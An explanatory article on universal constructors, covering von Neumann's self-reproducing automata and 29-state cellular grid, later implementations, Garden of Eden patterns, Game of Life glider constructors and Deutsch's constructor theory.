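# Universal constructors, from von Neumann's self-reproducing automata to constructor theory

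## What is a universal constructor?

A universal constructor is a programmable machine that could build anything any machine can build. The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the idea in the late 1940s while working out how a machine might copy itself, and he went on to design such a machine inside a simplified grid world. The physicist David Deutsch returned to the idea in 2012 as part of constructor theory, a proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. He has since developed the theory with Chiara Marletto. Nobody has built a universal constructor, but the idea raises a question that also comes up in arguments about advanced AI, which is whether all matter would become raw material for a machine that could build any physically possible object.

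The answer depends on what "could build" covers, which is vague in ordinary speech. People who say that a factory makes cars usually leave out the steel and electricity it uses and the scrap it produces, whereas Deutsch's vocabulary includes them.

### Constructors, substrates and programs

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a constructor as anything that causes a transformation in other things and keeps its ability to cause it again. A car factory robot that presses flat steel sheets into doors is a constructor because it can press another door after each one. A chemical catalyst is a constructor for the same reason. A stick of dynamite is not a constructor because it can transform its surroundings only once.

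A constructor's substrates are the things it transforms. For the robot, these include the steel, the energy it uses and the offcuts it leaves. Deutsch uses the example of a machine with a battery to show why energy counts as a substrate. Suppose the robot carries its own battery, which runs out after the thousandth door. The robot cannot press another door after that run, so by definition it was not a constructor when the run began. This means the previous run did not leave it a constructor either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier run, so the robot was never a constructor. Counting the battery as a substrate avoids this problem. The robot without its battery is then a constructor, and a charged battery is one of its inputs.

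Even then, a real robot only approximates the definition, because it ruins some doors and slowly wears out. Deutsch presumes that no perfect constructor exists in nature.

A constructor performs a task, which specifies the permitted input states and the output state or states that each must become. The robot's task is roughly to turn a steel sheet and a charged battery into a door, offcuts and a drained battery. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and repeatably something could perform it. A task covers only the inputs it lists, so if someone feeds the robot plywood, the definition allows it to do anything. "This machine can build doors" is therefore always short for "this machine can build doors out of these things", and a machine that could build every possible object from suitable materials might still be unable to build any of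 them from the materials at hand.

With different instructions, the robot welds bonnets instead. This makes it a programmable constructor, one whose task depends on the program it is given. Another example is the ribosome, a cluster of large molecules in living cells that strings amino acids together into proteins. A strand of RNA specifies which protein to make. Deutsch treats the ribosome and its helper molecules as the programmable constructor and the RNA as the program.

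A programmable constructor's repertoire is the set of tasks it can be programmed to perform. What it does to the matter around it depends on the program. The factory robot's repertoire might consist of a few hundred pressing, welding and painting jobs. Deutsch defines a universal constructor as one whose repertoire is the union of the repertoires of all possible programmable constructors.

A universal constructor need not be infinitely complicated, because it may build its tools first. Programmed to make microchips, it would first build a chip-making machine and then pass the silicon to it. Deutsch allows for this by letting each task include a fixed amount of set-up, which depends on the constructor and the task but not on how many chips are later requested.

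### Computers output symbols, constructors output objects

The model for the universal constructor was the universal computer, a machine that can be programmed to carry out any computation that any computer can. Alan Turing described one in 1936. His machines have a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step the machine inspects one square, and its state and that digit determine how the tape moves, what the machine writes and which state it enters next. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained how one such machine can do the work of all the others, including machines twice its size. A finite set of rules defines each machine, so a description of it can be written on the tape. The universal machine reads this description and behaves as the described machine would. Von Neumann thought this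 no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions.

Turing's machines were too narrow for von Neumann's purpose because they produce only marked tape. He wanted "an automaton whose output is other automata". The physicist Vlatko Vedral makes the same contrast for lay readers in a 2026 blog post, *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors*. He writes that computers cannot reproduce, whereas a constructor would resemble a 3D printer that makes a burger, a house or a car at the press of a button.

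A universal computer does not do everything a universal constructor would. Deutsch accepts that for any physical process, some program renders it as accurately as one likes. But the theory of computation does not specify which physical system a given program renders, and finding that out takes physics. A rendering also lacks the physical effects of the real object, so a rendered car door, for example, does not keep out the rain.

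Deutsch sorts tasks by whether the input and the output are abstract (information) or physical. The examples in brackets come from the car factory.

| | Abstract output | Physical output |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract input** | Computation (adding up the week's door count) | Preparation (producing a door that meets a written specification) |
| **Physical input** | Measurement (gauging the thickness of a sheet) | Other construction (pressing a sheet into a door) |

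A universal computer is universal only in the top-left cell, computation. A universal constructor would cover all four cells, because it could build any computer or measuring instrument it needed. Deutsch remarks that scientists have studied computation, measurement and preparation at length but have paid little attention to the bottom-right cell. The word "preparation" could mislead, because making a steel door from a written specification also requires steel, which a full statement of the task would have to list.

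### Universality, self-reproduction, self-sufficiency and speed

A machine can have one of these four properties without another: it can build anything, it copies itself, it obtains its own supplies, and it does all of this quickly. People often picture a universal constructor as having all four.

Bacteria reproduce, and photosynthesising ones also come close to supplying themselves, since they need little more than small molecules and light. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral argue in *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) that accurate self-reproducers such as bacteria must contain a programmable constructor, which carries out the instructions in their DNA. But bacteria can make only a narrow range of things. Their ribosomes make proteins, and no one expects to find a gene that would make a bacterium produce a steel door.

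Von Neumann gave an example of universality without self-reproduction. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published posthumously in 1966, lists "construction-universality" and "self-reproduction" as separate questions. It describes a general builder that makes any machine whose description it receives, using up the description as it works. If the builder receives its own description, it makes a second builder but uses up the instructions, so the second builder has none to read. His full design solves this by adding a device that copies descriptions and a controller that runs the builder and the copier in turn.

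The same builder was far from self-sufficient. It floated among an unlimited supply of finished parts, and von Neumann put off the problem of fuel. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, adds that the design had no means of maintaining itself against damage. Engineers who have thought about real factories tend to give these jobs to separate equipment. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the engineer von Tiesenhausen's proposal for a self-replicating factory on the surface of a moon or planet. One subsystem acquires raw materials and refines them into feedstock, another turns the feedstock into parts, and the subsystem labeled the "universal constructor" assembles the parts.

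The definition of a universal constructor has changed to include self-sufficiency. In 2012, Deutsch took a supply of naturally occurring raw materials as given. Marletto and colleagues now write that the user supplies only a program, and that the machine must provide its own power and raw materials and maintain itself. Under this newer definition, von Neumann's builder would not be universal, however many things it could make. It is clearer to use "universal" only for the range of things a machine can make and to name self-sufficiency separately, because evidence of a wide range is not evidence that the machine can supply its own power and materials.

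Neither definition includes speed. Deutsch leaves it out for computers because no single design makes the best use of time and memory on every problem, so no computer would count as universal if the definition set limits on them. A universal constructor partly avoids this problem because it can build a specialised machine for a job, and the work then uses much the same resources as that machine would need anyway. But the definition doesn't limit how long the building takes, which could be a minute or a million years. An ordinary stamping press, by contrast, is very fast but makes only one thing. *From Idea to Reality* quotes von Neumann's warning that calling an automaton fast or slow is meaningless "without telling in what milieu it operates".

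### Cellular automata, and what "universal" ranges over

Von Neumann worked out his design in detail for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. All the cells update in steps by a single rule that depends only on nearby cells. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's manuscript, adds in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969) that one of the states must be blank, meaning that a blank cell with blank neighbours stays blank.

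Burks mentions a very simple rule that shows how an update works. Each cell is either 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 if any of its neighbours is 1. Let the neighbours be the four cells that share an edge with it, and let a cell that is already 1 stay 1. Start with a single 1 in the middle of a small grid:

```
step 0         step 1         step 2

0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
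0 0 1 0 0      0 1 1 1 0      1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0      0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0
```

All cells update at the same time, based on the grid from the previous step. At step 0 the cell directly above the centre has a 1 below it, so it becomes 1 at step 1. The cell diagonally up and to the left of the centre has four neighbours, all 0 at step 0, so it stays 0 at step 1. By then two of those neighbours have become 1, so the diagonal cell becomes 1 at step 2.

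Burks brings up the rule because, in a sense, the first 1 has reproduced itself. If a lone cell counts as a machine, self-reproduction is trivial, so he requires a self-reproducing automaton to also be able to compute whatever a Turing machine can. Von Neumann had met the same difficulty with growing crystals, which copy themselves by any naive definition. He suggested requiring that a self-reproducing system also be able to pass on mutations.

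Building something in a cellular automaton means putting a region of cells into chosen states. Burks points out that even "moving" an object across the grid amounts to copying it to the new place and destroying the original. Von Neumann's cells all obey the same rule and have the same 29 possible states, so any blank patch of grid is as good a raw material as any other. His choice of rule therefore settled in advance the question about matter that opened this section, but there is no such guarantee for real materials such as iron and hydrogen.

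A universal machine is always universal over some class, and a claim that a machine is universal cannot be checked until that class is stated. In the result that Burks states, von Neumann's constructor is universal only over patterns that are "initially quiescent", meaning that every cell starts in one of ten resting states. The restriction is practical, because a half-built machine that was already active could interfere with its own construction. Similarly, Deutsch observes that the claim that a Turing machine can match "every other computer" has no precise meaning until someone specifies what counts as a computer, and that only the laws of physics can determine that. For a physical universal constructor, the class is every programmable constructor that the laws of physics allow, and no one yet knows everything that belongs to it.

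## How did von Neumann design a machine that can build any machine, including itself?

Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things people make with it, and the same seems to hold for any machine that makes another. The first machine must somehow contain a full description of the second, plus equipment to interpret the description and carry it out. A line of machines that build machines should therefore get simpler with each generation. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which form the first part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he remarked that anyone can talk himself into either of these contradictory views within a minute and find it obvious.

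Von Neumann had presented the puzzle and his solution a year earlier, in September 1948, at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain. His interest in it came out of his work on computers. According to Ferrarini (2025), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton*, he wanted to design better computers, saw that nervous systems could do things no computer could, and looked for a single theory to cover both. Self-reproduction was a striking example of what organisms did and machines did not. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he looked for a universal builder because he wanted self-reproducing machines that could also carry out arbitrary useful tasks. A machine that only copies itself can be much simpler, as Christopher Langton later showed with loops on a grid.

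### Parts floating in a reservoir

In von Neumann's first model, the builder floats in a reservoir of ready-made parts, of about a dozen kinds according to the Hixon lecture. The most detailed list, which has eight kinds, comes from three talks he gave to a small group of friends in June 1948. Burks reconstructed the talks from the listeners' notes and memories for his edition of von Neumann. Four of the parts handle signals: one fires if either of its inputs is active, one fires if both are, one fires if the first is active and the second is not, and one is a steady source of signals. The other four are mechanical: a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to zero length when it receives a signal, a part that welds two others together, and a part that cuts them apart.

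To join two girders, the builder places a muscle between a point on one and a point on the other. The muscle contracts to pull the points together, the welding part fuses them, and the muscle relaxes. The builder finds its parts by touch, using two protruding probes, and tests whatever bumps into them. For example, it distinguishes a girder, which does not transmit a signal, from a muscle, which contracts. The builder's instructions are made from the same kinds of parts. Burks describes them as a zigzag chain of girders, in which an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0.

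Von Neumann admitted that the choice of parts was a matter of common sense. Parts as capable as whole organisms would assume what he wanted to explain, while single atoms would require the theory to deal with quantum chemistry. He said that even choosing sensible parts meant one had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, because the model could not explain why the molecules in living things are the way they are.

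The model was also hard to make precise. A builder has to bring its welder to the right spot on the right part, and Burks points out that rules for this soon become complicated without adding anything to the logic of self-reproduction. During a discussion of the model, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a grid of cells would be easier to treat mathematically, and von Neumann adopted the idea. He thought a first attempt should leave out geometry, motion, forces and chemistry, and later work should bring them back roughly in that order. He began the grid manuscript in the autumn of 1952 and worked on it for about a year. He also planned a version with neuron-like cells that tire after firing, and another based on the equations that govern diffusion, but he wrote neither.

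### One description, used twice

The logic of the solution is the same in the reservoir and on the grid. Let X be any machine and let d(X) be a description of it, stored as a chain of parts or a row of cells. The design has three units:

- A builds X when it receives d(X).
- B copies d(X), whatever X is.
- C runs A and B, attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and sets it loose.

A, the universal builder, is a fixed machine, but it can build things larger than itself because a larger product comes with a longer description. B is a simpler device, which von Neumann compared to the office machine that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.

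Call the three units together D, so that D = A + B + C, and supply D with some description d(X). The process runs as follows:

```
start           D + d(X)
C runs B        D + d(X) + d(X) + d(X)
C runs A        D + d(X) + d(X) + X
C sorts them    [D + d(X)]   and   [X + d(X)]
```

B has turned one description into three, and A has used one up in building X. Nothing in these steps depends on what X is, so X can be D itself:

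```
[D + d(D)]   →   [D + d(D)]   and   [D + d(D)]
```

A machine carrying its own description has produced a second machine with the same description, and the second can repeat the process. In the Illinois lectures, the copier B made only two copies, which left the parent without a description. Burks added that a third copy leaves each machine with one. The order of the steps does not matter much. In the Hixon lecture, the constructor A builds first and B copies afterwards.

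The scheme avoids an infinite regress. If a machine had to contain a full description of everything inside it, that description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann also explained the difficulty in terms of size. On the grid, he described a machine by listing the state of every cell in a rectangle drawn around it, plus six numbers for the rectangle's position and dimensions, with a punctuation mark after each entry. If each entry and each mark takes at least one cell, a rectangle of *n* cells needs a description of at least 2*n* + 12 cells. A machine that filled 100 cells would need at least 212 cells for its description, which could not fit inside it.

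In von Neumann's design, d(D) describes A, B and C but not itself. The new machine still gets a description because B copies the parent's, and copying a string doesn't require a description of it. A carries out d(D) as instructions, while B only duplicates its marks and would copy a meaningless string the same way.

C is part of D, and its job is to make D reproduce. Von Neumann avoided circularity by specifying A, B and C for an arbitrary X before choosing a particular one. Once D exists, someone can write d(D) and attach it to D without altering D. None of the three units can reproduce on its own, and C only switches the other two on, joins things together and separates them.

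Von Neumann also considered a machine that inspects itself instead of using a description, but he saw a practical obstacle. To find out what state a cell is in, a machine must send signals into it, and in a working machine those signals could activate other parts and change what is being inspected. A description made of resting cells avoids this problem because it stays as it is. He also thought it very likely that a general method of copying machines directly would run into logical paradoxes of self-reference, but he gave no proof. His design therefore shows that the description-copying scheme is sufficient for self-reproduction, but leaves open whether it is necessary. Marletto has since argued that it is necessary for accurate self-reproduction under laws of physics like ours.

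### Inherited changes and the threshold of complexity

The scheme can also produce something in addition to a copy. If D is given the description d(D + F), where F is any other machine, D builds another D, attaches the description to it, and builds an F as well. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which is duplicated in reproduction and also causes an enzyme to be produced.

The effect of a random change depends on where it falls. Damage to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C produces an altered child, which will usually be sterile. But if the change is in the part that covers F, the child reproduces normally and makes a slightly different product, F′. Its children do the same, because B copies the altered description exactly. A change to F itself would not be inherited, because each new F comes from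 the description, not from the old F.

Von Neumann concluded from this that there was a threshold of what he called "complication". A machine below it can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others at least as complicated as itself. By complication he meant how involved a machine's operations are, but he expected a threshold even under the crudest measure, the number of parts. He said he had no good estimate of that threshold, but guessed that it was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

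The threshold was a conjecture. Von Neumann had no definition of complication and did not expect one until people had studied more examples, just as physicists had to study simple heat engines and mechanical systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. His scheme establishes the narrower result that a machine can build another without any loss of complexity. In one sense it even allows a gain, because if D starts with a description of D plus an attached F, the child has an F that its parent lacked. But somebody had to write the description of F, and von Neumann held that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. He said little about where new descriptions might come from. He noted that self-reproducing machines would collide as they spread across a grid, and that such conflicts might act as a kind of natural selection, but he thought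 the idea needed much more work.

### The 29 states

So far the argument has taken A for granted. Von Neumann's lectures say that designing it would be laborious but not difficult in principle. His grid manuscript sets out to do it, using square cells that each respond to the four cells they share an edge with. Their 29 states fall into five kinds:

| Kind of state | How many | Role |
|---|---|---|
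| Blank | 1 | Empty space, which is also the raw material |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries signals up, down, left or right (four directions, each resting or excited) |
| Special transmission | 8 | Also carries signals in four directions, but erases ordinary and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Combines signals and splits them |
| Sensitised | 8 | Brief stages between a blank cell and a finished one |

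Signals are pulses that move one cell per step along a line of transmission cells. Here `>` is a resting cell that points right and `*` marks the excited one:

```
step 0    >*  >   >   >
step 1    >   >*  >   >
step 2    >   >   >*  >
```

Where two lines run into the same transmission cell, a pulse on either one excites it, so the cell works as an "or" gate. A confluent cell works as an "and" gate. It sends out a pulse, two steps later, only if all the transmission cells that feed it were excited at once. The pulse goes to every neighbour that can receive it, so a confluent cell can also split one signal into two.

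The grid has no "not" gate. Such a gate gives an output when it receives no input, so a machine that contained one could start running before it was finished. To get the effect of "not", a machine on this grid erases a cell to break a line and rebuilds the cell later.

Construction also works by pulses. The first pulse to reach a blank cell puts it into a sensitised state. Over the next three or four steps, the cell goes through further sensitised states that depend on whether a pulse arrives (1) or does not (0), and it finishes in one of nine resting states. Umberto Pesavento, who later programmed a version of the machine, gives the full code in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995):

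| Direction of the finished cell | Ordinary | Special |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10000 | 1011 |
| Up | 10001 | 1100 |
| Left | 1001 | 1101 |
| Down | 1010 | 1110 |

The sequence 1111 makes a confluent cell. Erasing a cell is quicker and takes only one step. A pulse from a special cell blanks an ordinary or confluent cell, and a pulse from an ordinary cell blanks a special cell.

### The constructing arm

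A machine on the grid builds by growing an arm, because it cannot reach out and place a part. The arm consists of two lines of cells side by side, one ordinary and one special. The machine creates and erases cells at the tip by sending timed sequences of pulses down both lines. Since each line can erase the other's cells, the two together can rewrite the end of the arm as well as the blank cells beyond it.

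Burks lists the sequences for each movement. An advance to the right begins with 1110 and 1101, which turn two blank cells near the tip into special cells. A single pulse then erases one of the ordinary cells there, and 10000 makes a new ordinary cell that points right. More sequences of this kind return the arm to its original shape, now one cell longer. Four similar routines advance the arm upward, retreat it left, retreat it down and deliver a starting pulse. In each retreat, the arm can leave two cells behind it in any resting states.

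The arm builds as it withdraws, which keeps it clear of the finished cells. It stretches to the top left corner of the rectangle where the new machine will stand. Then it advances along a row and leaves two finished cells at each step back, completing a strip two cells high. It drops down and repeats this until it has filled the rectangle. The new machine stays completely still until the arm sends a starting pulse into its bottom left cell from below. The arm then retracts to where it began, leaving blank cells behind.

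The instructions are on a tape, a row of cells to the right of the machine. A blank cell stands for 0 and an ordinary cell pointing down stands for 1. The tape stays still, unlike the tape of Turing's machine. To read a cell, the constructor extends a loop of transmission cells to it.

The machine reads a tape cell by sending 10101 around the loop and through the cell. If the cell already points down, which represents a 1, all five signals pass through and 10101 comes back. If the cell is blank, which represents a 0, it absorbs the first four signals, 1010, because they are the code for building a cell that points down. The cell turns into one, and only the final 1 gets through. The machine can tell a 0 from a 1 by what returns, but either way the cell now holds a 1, so the machine has to restore the correct value as it moves the loop along.

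Wires also had to cross, but two lines of cells on a flat grid cannot pass over each other. Von Neumann instead sent the signals along a shared line, each with its own code. An encoder at the entrance turns a single pulse into a code such as 11010, and only the matching decoder further along the line responds. This works as long as the signals are far enough apart in time not to overlap.

### Burks's completion and the first implementation

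Von Neumann stopped before he had quite finished the tape unit, and he died in 1957. Burks found many errors in the manuscript, and they spread because later parts reused earlier ones. Some required considerable redesign, but he judged all of them correctable. Burks's final chapter in the 1966 book completes the design, including the constructing arm and the unit that controls it.

Burks states as a theorem that the 29-state grid can hold a universal constructor. The constructor reads a coded description of any machine whose cells all start at rest from its tape, builds the machine, gives it a tape with any specified contents and starts it. The constructor reproduces itself when its tape describes the constructor and it copies that description onto the new tape. No constructor can build certain patterns that do not start at rest.

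Almost thirty years later, in 1994, Pesavento and Renato Nobili became the first to run such a machine on a computer, using a modified rule. They gave the confluent cell three extra states so that signals could cross directly, raising the total number of cell states from 29 to 32. Direct crossing let them replace von Neumann's shared line with much smaller parts. Pesavento notes that a more elaborate change to the rule would have allowed crossing with the original 29 states.

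Their machine reads its tape in groups of five bits. The group 11001 moves the arm right, 10101 moves it up and 10011 moves it down, while 11101 delivers the starting pulse. The group 11011 is a marker that switches the machine to its next phase. Any other group writes a cell and moves the arm one place left. Since each cell of the product takes five bits, the tape is about five times as large as the product.

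The published demonstration took 449,127 steps:

| Phase | Begins at step |
|---|---|
| Move the arm to where the new tape will start | 0 |
| Go back to the beginning of the tape | 14,033 |
| Read the whole tape, moving the arm one cell per bit to measure out the length | 28,270 |
| Read the tape backwards, copying each bit | 168,036 |
| Go forward to the building instructions | 308,223 |
| Build the described pattern and start it | 322,390 |

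In the fourth phase, the machine does B's job by copying the tape bit by bit, without interpreting the bits except to detect the 11011 markers. In the last phase, it does A's job by decoding the same tape five bits at a time and building from it.

In this run, however, it built a small loop of transmission cells. Copying itself would take far longer than the 449,127 steps. Pesavento writes that complete self-reproduction would take too long to simulate in the demonstration, because the time needed to read a bit grows with its distance along the tape. A rough calculation gives a minimum. A pulse moves one cell per step, so going to the bit at position *n* and back takes at least 2*n* steps, and reading *N* bits in turn takes at least *N*(*N* + 1) steps. A constructor of only 1,000 cells would have a tape of about 5,000 bits. A single pass along it would take at least 25 million steps, and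 the machine makes three full passes.

The demonstration shows both halves of the scheme, copying and building, working on a pattern much simpler than the machine itself. Pesavento also published a constructor that runs under von Neumann's original 29-state rule, but it could not copy its tape, so it could not have reproduced.

### DNA, physics and the grid

Von Neumann compared his scheme to heredity in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He wrote that the description plays roughly the part of a gene and that B performs "the fundamental act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material". Biologists have since found the same division of labour in cells. Enzymes copy DNA regardless of what it codes for, as B does, and ribosomes build proteins by reading RNA copies of it, as A does. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university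 lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who wrote in 2012 that the genetic code contains "a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

Von Neumann named one limit of the comparison himself. His d(D) specifies every part of the new machine, whereas a gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues" and relies on the organism around it for the rest. He thought this shortcut was important in its own right and that nobody would really understand living things without understanding it. Pesavento adds that the grid machines are poor models of organisms because they have no tolerance for faults. Cells keep working despite constant small errors.

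Deutsch objects instead that the move to a grid cut von Neumann's theory off from physics. This is fair, but the separation began earlier, when von Neumann filled his reservoir with finished parts and set aside both energy and what the parts were made of. The grid also removed motion and any differences between pieces of raw material. Von Neumann meant to leave these things out only temporarily, but he died before putting any of them back.

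The argument with A, B and C shows that if a universal builder exists, adding a copier and a controller gives a machine that reproduces itself. For the reservoir, von Neumann was confident that somebody could work out the details of such a builder, but he had not done so. On the grid, he and Burks worked them out cell by cell, so the builder certainly exists there, and the apparent rule that a machine can only make something simpler than itself is false. The argument also holds for machines made of atoms, but nobody has yet produced a universal builder of that kind.

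## What can a universal constructor not build, even in a cellular automaton?

On the 29-state grid, von Neumann's constructor can build any pattern whose cells all start at rest, so it can produce many active patterns indirectly. Its arm cannot directly write a computer in the middle of a calculation, because that computer contains moving pulses, but the constructor can build the same computer at rest and let it run. Ferrarini therefore describes the buildable patterns as those that can arise from a resting pattern after it starts.

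A universal constructor cannot build every pattern. In an example from von Neumann's book, an ordinary transmission cell and a special one sit side by side on an otherwise blank grid, both excited and pointing at each other. Each kind of cell erases the other, so one step later both are blank. The constructor's arm could build the two cells at rest, but it would then have to excite both at once and get out of the way within a single step. No other machine could build the pattern either. Something must have excited the two cells one step earlier, and since the rest of the grid is now blank, something else must have erased it in that same step. That eraser must also have been erased in the same step, and so on. Each cell can erase only the one it points at, so a finite number of cells cannot complete the chain.

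Ferrarini finds the restriction to resting patterns reasonable, since a machine that stays still until someone starts it is easier to control, and a pattern that destroys itself in one step is of little use. A critic quoted by Freitas and Merkle argues that what counts as "universal" construction depends on context, so it takes work to ensure that a universal constructor can build a universal constructor. Von Neumann's choice of class settled this implicitly, because his machine can sit at rest and so belongs to the class.

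### Patterns without a predecessor

The two cells that erase each other form a Garden of Eden pattern, which is a pattern that no earlier state of the grid can turn into. It can exist only if someone puts it there at step 0. Edward Moore, who studied such patterns in 1962, took the name from John Tukey.

A simpler rule shows how a pattern can lack a predecessor. In a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, every cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. No row can produce the pattern 01001. Suppose seven cells, *a* to *g*, had produced it in positions *b* to *f*. The first 1 needs at least two 1s among *b*, *c* and *d*. If *c* were 1, the 0s on either side of that 1 would force *b* and *d* to be 0, leaving too few 1s. So *c* is 0, and *b* and *d* are 1. The next 0 in the pattern then forces *e* to be 0, and the one after it forces *f* to be 0. But the final 1 needs two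 1s among *e*, *f* and *g*, which is impossible because *e* and *f* are both 0.

The majority rule also loses information. A lone 1 among 0s disappears, so these two rows have the same future:

```
before   0 0 0 0 0        before   0 0 1 0 0
after      0 0 0          after      0 0 0
```

Moore proved that a cellular automaton that loses information must have Garden of Eden patterns, which have no predecessor. Information is lost when two patterns that differ in only finitely many cells have the same successor. Myhill (1963) proved the converse in *The converse of Moore's Garden-of-Eden theorem*.

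Both proofs count patterns. The lecture slides *Garden-of-Eden -theorem* (2026) set out the method. Under the majority rule, a row can be divided into *k* blocks of five cells. There are 32 possible blocks, but 00000 and 00100 are interchangeable, so the row has at most 31^*k* different successors. Each successor is 5*k* − 2 cells long, because the count excludes the two end cells, which also depend on cells outside the row. There are 2^(5*k* − 2), or 32^*k*/4, patterns of that length, and this number first exceeds 31^*k* at *k* = 44. The patterns are then 218 cells long, and there are more of them than the rule can produce, so at least one has no predecessor.

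Myhill's direction uses the same two numbers, starting from the fact that 01001 has no predecessor. There are 32^*k*/4 ways to fill 5*k* − 2 cells when everything outside them is 0. Each successor fits into *k* blocks of five cells, none of which can be 01001, so there are at most 31^*k* successors. Once *k* reaches 44, there are more starting patterns than successors, so two starting patterns must have the same successor. On a two-dimensional grid, more cells lie along the edge, but the edge grows more slowly than the area, so the same comparison works for a large enough square.

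Von Neumann's constructing arm depends on erasing. A special pulse blanks an ordinary cell whichever way that cell points, so different patterns end up the same. By Moore's theorem, the grid must then have Garden of Eden patterns, which no constructor can build, however well designed. A reversible rule would avoid this, because under it every arrangement of the grid has exactly one predecessor. Ferrarini notes that such grids have no Garden of Eden patterns, but adds that von Neumann could hardly have designed one with the mathematics of his day.

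### Building with gliders in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life (1970) has only two states per cell and no special provision for building. Each cell has eight neighbours, including diagonals. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A lone live cell dies, so Moore's theorem applies to Life too. Roger Banks found the first Garden of Eden pattern in Life in 1971. Steven Eker found the smallest known one, which specifies 88 cells, in 2017.

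Two small Life patterns matter most for construction:

```
glider       block

. O .        O O
. . O        O O
O O O
```

The block never changes. The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so it can carry a signal or serve as a projectile. According to *Glider synthesis*, a page on the enthusiast-run encyclopedia LifeWiki, two gliders can collide in 71 different ways, of which 28 leave nothing and six leave a block. Further gliders can hit the debris and turn it into something else. With the right collisions, gliders sent one at a time from the same direction can build anything that gliders can build at all. The recipe is then a list of when each glider arrives and along which line.

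A universal constructor in Life is a machine that reads such a recipe and fires the gliders. Paul Chapman built a prototype in 2004 that read its recipe from a fixed tape, according to the blog *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*. In 2010 Andrew Wade released Gemini, which moves across the grid by building a copy of itself some distance away and destroying the original. On average it travels 2,560 cells along one axis and 512 along the other every 16,849,793 steps. Unlike Pesavento's demonstration of von Neumann's machine, Gemini builds a complete copy of itself when run.

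Gemini can itself be built. In 2015 Dave Greene found a way to make it from 173,449 gliders. Later designs need far fewer, because they store the recipe in the gaps between gliders. *Current RCT Technology, Part 1* (2022) traces this idea to Gustavo Rehermann in 2015 and the first prototypes to 2018. A few gliders collide to form a machine that measures a very long distance, decodes the recipe from that distance and produces the other gliders the recipe calls for. Designers needed 17 starting gliders in September 2020 and 16 in April 2022. Fifteen are now known to be enough for any object that gliders can build, whatever its size.

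Construction can take a lot of space and time even when it starts from few parts. A recipe of *n* bits picks out one of 2^*n* possibilities. If a single distance holds the whole recipe, only 100 bits can require a gap of about 10^30 cells, and a glider needs four steps to cross each one. The complexity of the product is then in the positions of the parts rather than their number, and somebody still has to work out those positions.

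### A stable pattern that no machine can make

The 15-glider result covers everything that gliders can build, but for decades nobody knew whether that included every stable object. Conway suspected that it didn't. In 1972 he offered $50 for a stable pattern whose only predecessor was itself, apart from debris some distance away. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* (Goucher, 2022) reproduces an email from twenty years later in which he asked for a "Godlike still-life", one that could only have existed for all time, and warned that "experience is a bad guide to large configurations". Small patterns almost always have predecessors, but a large random pattern almost certainly contains a Garden of Eden pattern.

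Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a finite pattern that cannot be built, because it can be on the grid at one step only if it was already there, in the same place, one step earlier. They began with small tiles that, repeated across the infinite grid, form a pattern that does not change from step to step. They then looked for tilings whose only predecessor is the tiling itself, checking each candidate with a SAT solver, a program that either finds a solution to a set of logical conditions or proves that there is none. The finite pattern is a patch of one such tiling, made from a 6-by-6 tile, and fits within a region of 22 by 28 cells.

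The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so a patch present at step 1,000 must have been present at step 0, and no glider, arm or other machine can have made it. Salo and Törmä added live cells around the edge to make the patch part of a finite object, with 374 live cells, that stays unchanged forever. Others soon cut this to 306, and LifeWiki's *Unique father problem* records a similar object with 154, which a Life enthusiast found in April 2025.

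The result is slightly weaker than what Conway asked for. Every predecessor must contain the patch, but the cells around it may have been different. It is still unknown whether there is a stable object whose live cells must all be present in every predecessor.

A Garden of Eden pattern has to change at the first step, because if it stayed the same it would be its own predecessor. The Salo and Törmä object is stable and obeys the rule at every step, yet if the only copy were destroyed, nothing could make another. So the laws of a world can permit an object that nothing in that world can build. This doesn't make a universal constructor any less universal, since it only has to build what some machine can build. Constructor theory similarly allows for physical tasks that no law forbids but whose constructor nobody could make from natural resources.

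An object can also be unbuildable even when its pieces can be built. Goucher reports that 20 gliders can make a single stabilised tile of the pattern, but the collisions need empty space on all sides, so the method cannot add a second tile to the first. Nobody knows how small an unbuildable object can be. LifeWiki lists completed searches that found recipes for every stable object of up to 23 live cells, which leaves the question open for sizes from 24 to 153.

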